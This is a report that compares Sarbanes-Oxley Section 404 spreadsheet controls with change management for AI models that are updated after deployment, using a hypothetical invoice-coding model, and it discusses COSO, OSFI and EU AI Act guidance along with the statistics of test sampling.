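# Change, access and retirement controls on spreadsheets under Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404, and whether they work for AI models updated after deployment

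## What Section 404 asks of a spreadsheet, and how AI models change after deployment

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US securities law, requires public companies to report each year on whether their internal controls over financial reporting work. Congress passed the Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. Internal controls are the processes a company uses to get reasonable assurance that its published accounts are reliable, such as approvals, reconciliations, limits on who can post to the ledger, and checks on the software that does the arithmetic. Much of that software consisted of spreadsheets, so from 2004 onwards companies had to work out who could change those files, how to test and approve changes, and what to do with old versions.

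Companies can now give AI models some of the work they do in spreadsheets, but these models change after they are validated. Staff retrain them, reword their instructions or connect them to new data, and vendors sometimes replace them. No published study appears to have tested whether spreadsheet controls work for models that change in these ways, so this report has to compare the controls one by one, starting with what the law requires.

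### Management's report and the auditor's

Section 404(a) requires the annual report to state that management is responsible for the controls and to include management's assessment of whether they were effective at the end of the financial year. Section 404(b) requires the accounting firm that audits the financial statements to attest to that assessment, and to do so the firm has to test controls itself.

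Many companies need only the first of these. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which writes the detailed rules, sorts companies mainly by public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. According to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a company is exempt from the auditor's attestation if its float is below $75 million, or if its float is below $700 million and its annual revenue is under $100 million. Most newly listed companies with revenue under $1.235 billion are also exempt for up to five years.

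That document is a proposal to widen the exemption. The attestation would still be required only for companies that have had a float of at least $2 billion for two years running and have reported publicly for at least five years. The SEC estimates that the change would exempt 1,596 more companies, about 60% of those that now have to comply. The proposal was still pending at the end of October 2026.

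The case for the rollback is mostly about cost. In 2019 the SEC estimated that attestation cost each company $210,000 a year. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office found that audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000 among 98 companies in the year they lost their exemption. For the 1,596 companies now in question, that comes to about $350 million. These companies are larger than the ones in that sample, so the $400 million that Umesh (2026) relays from the *Financial Times* in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* looks about right.

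It is harder to say what investors would lose. Older research, which the SEC reviews, found that auditors' testing revealed control deficiencies that management had not disclosed. But a later study of low-revenue companies that the SEC exempted in 2020 found no significant decline in the quality of their controls or reporting. Fewer than 6% of exempt companies voluntarily paid for an attestation in 2024, which suggests that most managers do not think it is worth the money. However, managers have no particular reason to count the benefit to other people's confidence in the market. The law professor George Georgiev (2026) objects to the proposal because Congress designed lighter treatment for new companies to be temporary, and the proposal would make it the permanent default for about 81% of domestic companies. He also doubts that Congress gave the SEC the authority to go that far.

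Either way, management's duty under Section 404(a) would remain. A company with a float of $1 billion would still have to assess the controls over its spreadsheets and models, but no auditor would give a separate opinion on whether the assessment was right.

### One formula, one material weakness

A hypothetical manufacturer has a public float of $900 million and a pre-tax profit of $40 million. It needs the attestation today but would no longer need it under the proposal. Its accounts department receives about 4,000 supplier invoices a month and must assign each to a ledger account. The most important choice is between repairs, whose full cost is deducted from this year's profit, and equipment, which is recorded as an asset on the balance sheet and reduces profit gradually over its useful life.

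A clerk has built a spreadsheet for this. If the supplier is on a list of equipment makers and the amount is $5,000 or more, a formula returns the equipment account. Otherwise it returns the repairs account.

Suppose somebody types an extra zero and the cutoff becomes $50,000. Over the year, 130 purchases averaging $20,000 are recorded as repairs instead of assets, which overstates expenses by $2.6 million. With a five-year life, the company would have charged $520,000 of depreciation on those machines anyway, so it understates its profit by $2.08 million, or 5.2%. An error is material if it is large enough to sway a reasonable investor. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, a paper on spreadsheet errors and fraud, put the likely threshold at 5% of an important bottom-line figure, which this error exceeds.

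The company would have a problem even if nobody had ever changed the cutoff. A material weakness is a deficiency in the controls, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditors of public companies. Under its standard *AS 2201*, a material weakness can exist even when the financial statements contain no material misstatement, and nobody may call a company's controls effective if it has even one material weakness.

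A loosely controlled spreadsheet is not always a material weakness, because the definition depends on whether the error would get through, and another control may stop it. If the finance director compares repair spending with budget every month, closely enough to notice an extra $200,000, the formula matters much less. The PCAOB does not require the auditor to test further controls over a risk when a higher-level check is precise enough to deal with it. Panko and Ordway, working from a standard the PCAOB has since replaced, come close to arguing that every such spreadsheet is a material weakness. They say that one spreadsheet with more than a remote chance of producing a material error is enough to make the whole assessment fail.

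The direct consequence of a material weakness is public embarrassment, because management has to report that the company's controls were ineffective. Studies cited by the SEC link ineffective controls to more restatements, a higher rate of later fraud, more insider trading, less accurate analysts' forecasts and a higher cost of capital. The weakness probably doesn't cause all of this, since small, young, loss-making companies are more likely to have deficient controls, and investors would charge them more for capital anyway.

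### Why spreadsheets became the awkward case

A company's IT department usually runs its main accounting system, and programmers there cannot put a change into live use without someone else's approval. Spreadsheets developed outside that arrangement. The person who needs a figure writes the formula, saves the file on a shared drive and emails it to a colleague, who adds a column. Anyone who can edit the file can change a formula, and the result looks just as reliable as before. At month end, someone copies the total into the ledger.

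Spreadsheets were already common in financial reporting when Section 404 took effect. During a Deloitte webcast in May 2005, Panko asked about 800 finance professionals whether their firms used spreadsheets of material importance in their financial reports, and 87.7% said yes. Panko and Ordway also compile audits of spreadsheets in use, which found errors in 94% of the files. The studies that counted errors by formula found them in 5.2% of formulas.

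That error rate compounds across a chain of formulas. If each of n formulas has an independent probability p of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.052 and 20 formulas between the raw data and the final total, that chance is about 66%. This is a rough guide, because real errors are not independent and some are trivial, but it explains how careful people produce unreliable spreadsheets.

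The number of serious errors is much less certain. Coopers and Lybrand, an accounting firm, found in 1997 that 91% of the spreadsheets it examined had an error of at least 5% in a bottom-line value. Two professional spreadsheet auditors whom Panko interviewed thought that about 5% of spreadsheets contained a "show stopper". Those numbers are too far apart to average, and Panko and Ordway admit that hard data are missing.

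Fraud is the other worry, and it can be very hard to spot. British tax inspectors found submitted spreadsheets in which a number had been typed as text. Excel displays such a number in the column but leaves it out of the sum, which reduces the tax bill. In the best-known case, John Rusnak, a currency trader at Allfirst, a US subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks, hid losses that reached $691.2 million. As a control, the bank's back-office staff were supposed to use independent data to estimate how much each trader stood to lose. Rusnak persuaded them to use figures from his own computer, and he falsified those figures.

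### The 2004 advice from PricewaterhouseCoopers

In July 2004 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) published *The Use of Spreadsheets*, a short paper on what companies should do about their spreadsheets before their first Section 404 reports. Neither Congress nor the SEC made PwC's advice law, and a company can satisfy Section 404 in other ways, but the paper is a convenient description of good spreadsheet control.

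PwC recommends five steps. A company lists the spreadsheets that feed its financial reports, rates each one by its use and complexity, decides what level of control each rating requires, compares that level with the controls already in place, and plans how to close the gaps. The manufacturer's invoice spreadsheet would rate as simple but important because it has one formula that matters, and the result goes straight into the ledger.

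The controls themselves number twelve:

1. Change control: somebody requests a change, makes it and tests it, and an independent person signs it off.
2. Version control: staff use only the current, approved file.
3. Access control: only named people may create, read, alter or delete the file.
4. Input control: somebody reconciles the data in the file with their source.
5. Security and integrity of data: locked cells protect formulas and fixed values.
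6. Documentation of what the spreadsheet is for and how it works.
7. A development lifecycle, from written requirements through design, building and testing to maintenance.
8. Back-ups.
9. Archiving: old files go to a separate place, read-only.
10. Logic inspection by someone other than the developer or user.
11. Segregation of duties, with defined roles, so that whoever makes a change does not also approve it.
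12. Overall analytics: checks on whether the results look plausible.

PwC expects the first five controls even for spreadsheets of low complexity and importance. The list has no separate entry for retirement. The closest controls are version control, which keeps people from using the old file, and archiving, which preserves it.

A Kodak error shows why input control is among the five basic controls. In 2005 Kodak restated its results and added $9 million to its loss because of an $11 million severance error in a spreadsheet, according to *Get rid of the spreadsheet blues*, an IT World Canada article by two PwC authors. Someone had entered too many zeros in an employee's accrued pay. On that account, every formula could have been correct, so change control over formulas would not have caught the error.

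Much of PwC's list applies existing audit categories to a single spreadsheet. Auditors already examine general IT controls under four headings: program development, program changes, access to programs and data, and computer operations. Automated controls depend on these. If the ledger system blocks duplicate payments, for example, auditors can rely on the block only to the extent that they are sure nobody has switched it off. In PwC's list, the development lifecycle corresponds to program development, change and version control to program changes, locked cells and file permissions to access, and back-ups to operations.

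The PCAOB requires the auditor to judge a company's controls against the same recognized framework that management used. In the United States, that is nearly always the framework from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a joint body of five accounting and finance associations. It divides internal control into five components: the control environment (roughly, whether the people at the top take control seriously), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. General IT controls and PwC's twelve controls are mostly control activities. The framework is broad enough to cover almost any technology, and in 2026 COSO issued guidance on generative AI.

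### The same invoices, with a model

Suppose the manufacturer now gives the job to an AI model. It licenses a language model from a vendor and has it fine-tuned (trained further) on 20,000 past invoices labeled with their correct accounts. A prompt (standing written instructions) sets out the company's policy on what counts as equipment. For each invoice, the system also retrieves the supplier's contract from a document store and gives it to the model. The model returns an account and a confidence score. Invoices scoring below 0.90 go to a clerk, and the rest go straight to the ledger.

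The finance department validates this system in January. By December it could have changed in any of these ways:

- Retraining fits the model again on new or additional data. The company might do this every year, to take in the latest invoices.
- Fine-tuning makes a narrower adjustment. The model keeps miscoding freight charges, so someone trains it further on 300 corrected examples.
- An edited prompt or threshold leaves the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as they were. A manager rewrites a sentence of the equipment policy, or lowers the confidence cutoff to 0.80 because the clerks have a backlog.
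- A new retrieval source changes what the model reads before it answers. The purchasing team adds a folder of draft contracts, some of which describe a purchase as a lease.
- The vendor brings out a new version. If the company calls the model by a general label and not by the exact name of one release, the vendor can point the label at the new version without anyone at the company lifting a finger.
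- Changed serving software affects how the model runs. An engineer moves it to different chips, or stores its weights at lower precision to save money. The rounding differs slightly, and an invoice that sat on the line between two accounts may land on the other side.
- Drift requires no edit at all. A big supplier redesigns its invoices, or the company starts leasing machines that it used to buy, and performance declines because the work no longer resembles the training examples.

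Spreadsheets can also change without anyone editing a cell. Microsoft updates Excel, the workbooks a file draws on change, and a supplier that changes its name drops off the equipment list. Still, the assumption that a spreadsheet changes only when a person changes it was close enough to the truth for a control that begins with a request for permission to make sense. For the model, two or three of the seven changes may involve no request from anyone at the company.

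The other difference is how much a reviewer can learn by inspecting the change. When the spreadsheet's cutoff goes from $5,000 to $50,000, a reviewer can read the formula and list the invoices affected. A change to the confidence threshold is nearly as easy to check, provided the company has kept the old scores. The reworded policy is harder to check because nobody can tell from reading it how the model will treat each of next month's invoices. After fine-tuning, an accountant who inspects the weights sees only millions or billions of unlabeled numbers.

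An update can also change how the model handles entries the editor didn't mean to affect. If the freight exercise cuts total errors from 120 a month to 80, errors on equipment could still rise from 5 to 25, because the model now treats large deliveries as running costs more often. At $20,000 each, those 25 errors would put $500,000 a month in the wrong account, up from $100,000.

The cautious response would be to treat every change as a new system, with fresh requirements, design, testing and sign-off. That may be reasonable for the annual retraining. But a one-sentence prompt edit that takes a minute to write would take weeks to approve, and staff would very likely bypass the process, as spreadsheet users did when the IT department was slow. Drift happens without anyone proposing a change, so there is nothing to put through the cycle. The manufacturer needs to know whether controls built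 for files that people edit can govern all seven kinds of change without a full development cycle each time.

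## Which files, settings and changes come under control

PwC's first step is an inventory, because a company has to find its spreadsheets before it can control them. For each file that feeds the financial reports, the company records the file's name, what it calculates, which amounts in the accounts depend on it, which departments built it and use it, and how often and how much people change it.

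PwC then grades each file by use and complexity. An operational file tracks work, such as a list of unpaid invoices. An analytical file helps managers review figures and make decisions. A financial file produces an amount that goes into the ledger or the published statements. Complexity is low if the file only stores information, moderate if it does simple calculations, and high if it depends on macros (small programs inside the workbook), linked workbooks or valuation models. The company applies more of the twelve controls to files with higher grades.

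The manufacturer's invoice spreadsheet is financial and moderate on these scales, so the five basic controls are probably not enough. The company would also want an independent inspection of the formula and a note explaining where the $5,000 cutoff came from.

The finance director also uses a spreadsheet to compare repair spending with budget each month. If the company relies on this comparison to catch mistakes in the invoice spreadsheet, it should grade the comparison as strictly as that file. On PwC's scale the comparison is analytical and moderate, and so seems to need less control, because it subtracts one column from another and nobody posts the result to the ledger. But if someone pastes the wrong budget into it, an extra $200,000 of repairs won't stand out and both controls fail at once.

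The same grading works for an AI model. The invoice model is financial in use and high in complexity on any reading, but the inventory has to record more about it than about a spreadsheet. *Guideline E-23* (2025), issued by Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on May 1, 2027. For any model that carries more than negligible risk, OSFI will expect an institution to record the version, deployment date, reviewer and approver, data sources, approved uses, known limitations and dependencies.

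Dependencies are easy to neglect because the damage appears elsewhere. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses those scores to set the sensitivity of the ward's alarms. The scoring system's vendor recalibrates it, which makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may then get worse, although nobody has changed them, because their developers tested them on the old scores.

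### What counts as the file

A spreadsheet keeps most of its logic, settings and data in one place. If two people have the same file they will usually get the same answer, and one version number is enough to identify it. The invoice model has no equivalent. To know which system coded an invoice on a given day, the company would need to record at least this much:

| Item | What to record | Who can change it |
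|---|---|---|
| Base model | Exact release | Vendor |
| Fine-tuned weights | Version, training examples, training settings | Data team |
| Prompt | Full text | Finance manager |
| Confidence cutoff | Current value | Finance manager |
| Document store | Folders included, date of last indexing | Purchasing team |
| Serving software | Version, type of chip, numerical precision | Engineers or vendor |

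A change in any row can send an invoice to a different account while the system keeps the same name.

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, published in February 2026, takes much the same approach. It applies the five components and 17 principles of COSO's 2013 framework to AI. COSO wants companies to treat models, their settings, prompts, thresholds, the products of fine-tuning and the indexes used for retrieval as configuration items, which means recording each version and requiring approval for changes. COSO is not a regulator, so companies don't have to follow it, but auditors already judge controls against its framework and will probably ask about the guidance.

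COSO's sample inventory entry is for a tool that reads invoices. It lists an owner, an objective, the data sources, the type of hosting, a criticality of "moderate" and the model, which is GPT-4o from an outside vendor. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4o, so an investigator could not tell from that name alone which one was running. COSO also asks for the version and a change log. It recommends regular scans or surveys to find AI tools that staff have adopted without telling anyone, as happened with many spreadsheets used in financial reporting.

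COSO also wants companies to reassess the risk of a significant change before it affects operations. A company can do this for a retraining or a new prompt. But COSO counts drift as a change too, and a company usually learns about drift from the errors it causes. The company can only decide beforehand what will trigger a response. In one of COSO's examples, the company retrains a forecasting model or restores an older version if the forecasts miss by more than a set tolerance two periods in a row.

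### When management relies on the output

According to COSO, AI tools in a finance department need much less evidence if management does not rely on them. Management relies on an AI system when it uses the system's output as part of its evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works in practice.

In COSO's examples, a company relies on a system's output if the system matches journal entries to their supporting documents and management approves the postings by looking only at that output. It does not rely on the output if the system merely suggests matches and the person responsible for the control redoes the matching for all or a sample of the items and documents the result. The company can keep fewer records in the second case. When it does rely on the output, COSO expects it to document the prompt, configuration and model version, justify its sampling, show how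 it resolved exceptions, and keep the evidence.

The manufacturer's management is relying on the model if it cites the model's coding as its reason to believe that repairs and equipment are in the right accounts. The company could argue that it is not relying on the model if a clerk recodes a sample every month.

That argument can be weak, because COSO's example does not set a minimum sample. After the freight exercise, the model miscoded 25 equipment purchases among 4,000 invoices a month. A random sample of 60 invoices would miss all 25 about 68% of the time. The company would learn very little about the other 3,940 invoices from such a check, and it shouldn't justify keeping less evidence.

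### What the US bank regulators left out

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 supervisory guidance on models for US banks. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and all three expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

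The regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic like that found in spreadsheets, and rule-based software that doesn't use such theories. In a footnote, they also exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving".

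If a bank were coding the manufacturer's invoices, SR 26-2 would not cover the $5,000 formula but would probably cover a conventional statistical classifier trained on the same 20,000 invoices. SR 26-2 would not cover the fine-tuned language model, which is a little odd because that model is harder to check than either the formula or the classifier.

The footnote that excludes generative AI also tells banks to let their own risk management decide what controls such tools need, so the exclusion does not mean that generative AI is safe or that banks can use it without controls. Section 404 still requires a listed bank to assess the controls over its accounts, whatever technology produces them. The exclusion for spreadsheets does not cover a workbook that estimates loan losses with a statistical method, which is still a model.

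Even if SR 26-2 covered language models, it would not impose strict rules on them. The regulators state that they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2, although they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. But without that coverage, banks lack a shared description of good practice for language models from their own supervisors. A bank could apply the guidance for other models, and much of it would fit, including the advice to validate and monitor a vendor's product even when the vendor keeps the details secret.

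OSFI, by contrast, includes AI in its definition of a model, and it kept the definition broad after institutions complained. According to the letter that accompanied OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, some asked whether they could exclude low-risk uses such as summarizing documents with ChatGPT. OSFI replied that institutions should use their judgment when rating each model's risk. This is closer to PwC's method, in which a file first goes on the list and is then graded to determine how much control it gets. That order seems better, since a tool that starts as a harmless summarizer may be drafting journal entries a year later.

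### When an update is large enough to count

Once the items are on the list, the company has to decide which changes to them need a full review. The European Union's AI Act contains one of the more developed legal tests for this. The test applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so it would not cover the manufacturer's invoice model, but the manufacturer has to make the same kind of decision.

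Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) quote the EU AI Act's definition of a "substantial modification" in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. It is a change made after the system has gone on the market or into use, which the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system needs a new assessment. If another company made the change, that company takes on the provider's duties.

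These duties do not apply yet. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use. For AI in regulated products, they start in 2028.

Schnurr applies the definition to three changes to a tool that ranks job applicants. The employer retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications, the employer lowers the cutoff for the shortlist, or the vendor replaces the underlying language model. These closely resemble the manufacturer's annual retraining, its lower confidence cutoff and its vendor's new release. Schnurr finds it uncertain whether any of them meets the definition, and the European Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026. Changes that the provider foresaw and assessed at the start do not count, so much depends on how broadly it described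 the system then. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly, and regulators have a reason to attach tests when they approve changes in advance.

Under the EU's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr summarizes, a new assessment does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. This works well for a spreadsheet, because Excel can trace which cells depend on the one that changed. But fine-tuning an AI model can affect any of its answers, so the company can't be sure which tests it can skip without running them.

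During OSFI's consultation, institutions asked how they could get approval for changes to a model that is always changing. OSFI told them to set their own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed. The final guideline also calls for processes to handle "autonomous re-parametrization", in which a model resets its own parameters.

An institution that finds reviews expensive gets to decide when it needs one, which is a weakness. OSFI limits this discretion by listing events that should prompt a review in any case, including changes to algorithms or parameters, significant changes in the data, and performance that breaches a threshold. The performance trigger is the most useful for a self-learning model because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing or reporting a change.

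### The one-third test

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) cover general-purpose AI models, which include most large language models. The Commission treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). The company then has to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it used. If it doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the EU AI Act classes as posing systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models.

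The manufacturer is nowhere near this. For many language models, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Suppose the vendor's model has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. If the 20,000 invoices average 1,000 tokens and the fine-tuning goes through them three times, it processes 60 million tokens and takes about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 0.0004% of the original. The manufacturer could repeat the exercise 83,000 times and still be below a third.

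The European Commission knew when it set the threshold that few modifications would reach it, and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. It also treats everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model's life, so a vendor could retrain its model very heavily without creating a new one in this sense. The test determines who owes the regulator documents. A finance department that used it to decide when to revalidate a model would almost never revalidate.

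### Four updates of 10%

Suppose a software firm adapts a general-purpose model for accountants and updates it every quarter, each time using 10% of the original training compute. Every update is far below a third of that compute, but the total reaches 30% after three updates and 40% after four.

If the firm measures each update against its latest version instead of the original, the shares appear to fall, from 10% to 9.1%, 8.3% and 7.7%. The Commission wrote its test for a single modification and included no rule for adding up a series, so a firm could stay below the limit by splitting a large modification into small ones. But if updates were simply added up, a model that gets a small refresh every month would eventually count as new, even if each refresh mostly replaced what the model had learned from the previous one.

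A company's own rules can fail in the same way. COSO lists "threshold creep" among the risks of automated transaction processing. If the manufacturer requires a second signature only for changes of 0.05 or more to the confidence cutoff, a manager can lower it from 0.90 to 0.86, then 0.82, then 0.80, without ever needing that signature. A reviewer who opens the settings will see 0.80 and can question it. Fine-tuned weights have no such readable value, so somebody has to run the current version and the January version on the same invoices to find the accumulated shift.

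Suppose the manufacturer accepts any update that adds less than 0.5 percentage points to the previous version's error rate. Four updates that each add 0.4 points would take the rate from 3% to 4.6%, or from 120 wrong invoices a month to 184. If the manufacturer compared every update with the January baseline instead, it would reject the second one, because the total increase would be 0.8 points.

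Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a measure for general-purpose models that works like this. They score the original model and the modified one on several capabilities and add up the differences:

d = Σ |Cₒ,ᵢ − Cₐ,ᵢ|

Here Cₒ,ᵢ is the original model's score on capability i and Cₐ,ᵢ is the modified model's. If successive updates keep moving each capability in the same direction, their distances add up exactly to the distance from the original. If one update reverses another, the distance from the original shrinks. This handles the monthly refreshes, because a model that keeps returning to roughly the same behavior stays close to the original.

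The formula counts improvements and deteriorations alike, so an accountant would need more than the distance it gives. In the freight example, errors on equipment rose by 20 a month while all other errors fell by 60. With error counts as the scores, the distance is 80, of which 60 is improvement. The 20 additional equipment errors put an extra $400,000 a month in the wrong account. The manufacturer should set a separate limit for each important account.

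The manufacturer should also compare the two versions invoice by invoice. Each version could make 80 errors on entirely different invoices, so 160 results would change while the error total stayed the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer broad capability scores for general-purpose models and consider item-by-item comparison better suited to narrow changes. Item-by-item comparison fits here because the manufacturer uses its model for one narrow task.

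### Whether the size of an edit predicts its effect

All this testing is necessary because a company can't tell from the size of an update how much the model's behavior will change. The Commission uses compute because more compute usually means more training data, and a model that has learned from a lot of new data will probably behave differently. That is plausible for very large modifications, but small ones are not necessarily harmless, since experiments have shown that small fine-tunes can have wide effects.

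Pacchiardi and colleagues treat compute and data as proxies for behavioral change and propose experiments to test how well these predict it. They know of no technique for predicting how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behavior, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities.

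Several of the manufacturer's changes, such as a new sentence in the prompt or a lower cutoff, use no training compute but can move invoices from one account to another. Pacchiardi and colleagues would rightly say that the model is unchanged. But the ledger receives the output of the whole system, so COSO's list of configuration items is a better guide to what needs control than any definition of a new model.

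The size of an edit to a spreadsheet doesn't reliably show how much it matters either, as the extra zero in the manufacturer's cutoff showed. PwC's change control doesn't exempt small edits, and the strictness of the process depends on the file's grade. The manufacturer can handle its model the same way, by recording and approving every change to a row of the table, however small, and basing the level of testing on the amounts at stake.

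## Requesting, testing and approving a change

Recording every change helps only if someone can tell good changes from bad ones before they reach the ledger. With a spreadsheet, one person edits a copy, and another compares it with the old file, recomputes the results and signs off. A company can ask for the same steps when it retrains a model, but nobody can compare the new model with the old one in the same way, and the other steps depend on that comparison.

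### One formula change, from request to new version

Suppose the manufacturer decides in June to raise the minimum cost at which a purchase counts as equipment from $5,000 to $7,500, starting July 1. The finance manager writes a request that states the new rule, the reason, the start date and the likely effect. The controller, who heads the accounting department, authorizes it. The clerk who maintains the invoice spreadsheet then edits a copy so that the approved file can stay in use.

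The new formula has to use the invoice date as well as the amount, which gives the clerk more ways to get it wrong. A colleague therefore reviews the copy, using Excel's Compare Files command. According to *Excel 2013 Spreadsheet Inquire* (2013), the command lists the differences between two workbooks cell by cell and colors them by type, so a changed formula stands out from a changed value. The new formula should be the only difference. If a supplier is also missing from the list of equipment makers, the reviewer returns the file to the clerk.

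The reviewer has to know the tool's settings, though. When someone deletes row 9, Excel automatically changes a sum over rows 6 to 9 into a sum over rows 6 to 8. Compare Files doesn't report that difference if one option is unticked.

Next, the reviewer works out the right answers without using the new formula. The reviewer invents a few invoices to test the boundaries, such as one for $7,499 dated July 1 and one for $5,000 dated June 30, and also reruns last month's invoices as if they had arrived in July. Only invoices from equipment makers for at least $5,000 but less than $7,500 should move. If there are nine of these, the reviewer can read them all.

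The reviewer then signs, the clerk saves the file under a new version number, and staff switch to it. The company keeps the request, the comparison, the test results and the signature together, so an auditor can follow what happened.

Comparing the structure of two versions of a spreadsheet settles month-end arguments about why a figure moved. Hunt (2009), in *An approach for the automated risk assessment of structural differences between spreadsheets*, points out that managers often can't tell whether the data changed or somebody altered the calculation. Hunt's method lists the structure of both versions, finds the differences and rates the risk of each one.

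### Spreadsheet change reviews

In *Governance of Spreadsheets through Spreadsheet Change Reviews*, Ferreira and Visser (2012) turned steps like these into a procedure for a whole organization. They developed it while evaluating spreadsheets for a corporate customer, and they wanted it to be light enough that people would follow it.

The organization first lists its spreadsheets, grades how critical they are, agrees on checklists and trains the reviewers. Each critical file gets one thorough review. After that, only structural changes, which affect how the file works rather than the data in it, need another review. The person who made the change asks a colleague to review it. The colleague uses a written description of the change and a comparison tool to check the changed parts and whatever connects directly to them.

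A satisfied reviewer signs a statement listing the changes and confirms that they meet the agreed controls and, to the reviewer's knowledge, add no operational risk. Signing makes the reviewer partly responsible for the result. A reviewer who isn't confident can decline to sign, and the file goes to an independent evaluator, who uses software to look for warning signs such as very long formulas or fixed numbers inside formulas. The evaluator can approve the change, ask for improvements and a second evaluation, or recommend rebuilding the file.

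Ferreira and Visser acknowledge that their method has drawbacks. Reviewers need time, and an important file can't go back into use until they finish. People also have to agree on which changes are structural. If the organization adds too many controls, users will find ways around them. Nobody had put the whole method into practice when Ferreira and Visser published it, so they could not report how many errors it catches.

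### A billion-dollar error from an unapproved formula

*Archiving* (2008) retells a case from PwC's 2004 paper in which an unapproved change to a formula at a major financial institution contributed to a $1 billion error in classifying securities. The institution also had poor documentation, too little testing and weak back-up procedures.

PwC did not name the institution, but it was probably Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company. National Mortgage News, in *ofheo ids 70 flawed accting systems at gse*, reported that Fannie Mae made a $1.1 billion error because an employee changed an Excel formula without approval. The size, cause and date (October 2003) fit, but Fannie Mae described a computational error rather than a wrong classification.

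The spreadsheet helped Fannie Mae apply a new accounting standard. According to Mortgage Daily's *$1.2 Billion Fannie Error Helps Case for More Oversight*, the correction raised unrealized gains on securities by $1.279 billion and shareholders' equity by $1.136 billion, but did not change the income statement. The mistake had therefore understated the company's equity, which suggests carelessness more than fraud. The company spoke of "honest mistakes".

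Fannie Mae's regulator wanted automation as well as better reviews. It noted that the company relied on over 70 spreadsheets and similar user-built systems in financial reporting alone. *OFHEO to Fannie Mae* (Accounting Today, 2004) reported that the regulator gave the company 30 days to submit a plan for automating them, or to explain why it shouldn't automate some.

A cell-by-cell comparison would have shown that somebody had changed the formula. But a reviewer might not have noticed that the new formula was wrong, because the calculation was complicated and the standard was only months old. To find the error, the reviewer would have needed to recompute the answer.

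JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses in 2012 show that approval alone doesn't catch errors. Thorne and Collins (2026) recount in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* that the bank's risk model divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the risk look smaller. The bank had approved the model under pressure, and staff kept it running by copying and pasting. A reviewer with time to redo the calculation could have found the error.

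It is hard to say how many spreadsheet failures a good change review would prevent. Thorne and Collins classify 121 publicly reported failures from 1995 to 2026. Formula and logic errors are the largest group, with 35 cases. Another 36 involve data that someone typed or moved incorrectly, which a review of formulas would mostly miss. Ten are failures of governance, a category that includes missing change control. But each case gets only one category, so missing change control may also have contributed to cases counted elsewhere. Some of the 35 formula and logic errors may have been present when the spreadsheet was first written, rather than introduced by a later change. The collection also leaves out errors that reviewers caught, since those weren't publicly reported.

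### Approving what nobody can read

The spreadsheet review works because the reviewer can read the difference between the versions and can compute the right answer. Reading the difference matters more, because a reviewer who can see which invoices the change can affect needs only a handful of tests. One test at $7,499 is as good as fifty, because the formula treats every amount from $5,000 to $7,499 in the same way.

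Reviewers can't read the change in a retrained model's weights the way they can read a change to a spreadsheet. KPMG, in *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024), calls a system a black box when people can observe its inputs and outputs but can't readily interpret how it reaches its decisions. A reviewer should still read the request, the training examples and the settings, since it is easy to mislabel a batch of freight invoices. But approval has to depend mainly on how the model behaves on a sample.

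Samples say less than people tend to think. Suppose an accountant picks 300 invoices at random and the new version codes every one correctly. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So the clean test rules out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases tested, if all of them are clean. An error rate of 1% would mean 480 wrong entries among the manufacturer's 48,000 invoices a year, or 2,000 at a company that handles 200,000.

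To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 tests with no errors. An accountant would have to establish the right answer for each one, which at two minutes per invoice would take 100 hours for one update.

The manufacturer's model gets about 3% of invoices wrong, so a test of 300 invoices should find about nine errors rather than none. Nine errors would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 1.5% to 5.6%. That range is too wide to show whether an update has broken a rule against adding more than half a percentage point to the error rate.

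Rare but expensive invoices are a bigger problem. If one invoice in 20 is for equipment, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 of them. Even if the model gets all 15 right, its error rate on equipment could still be 18%. The company should draw a separate sample for each account that could significantly change the profit figure.

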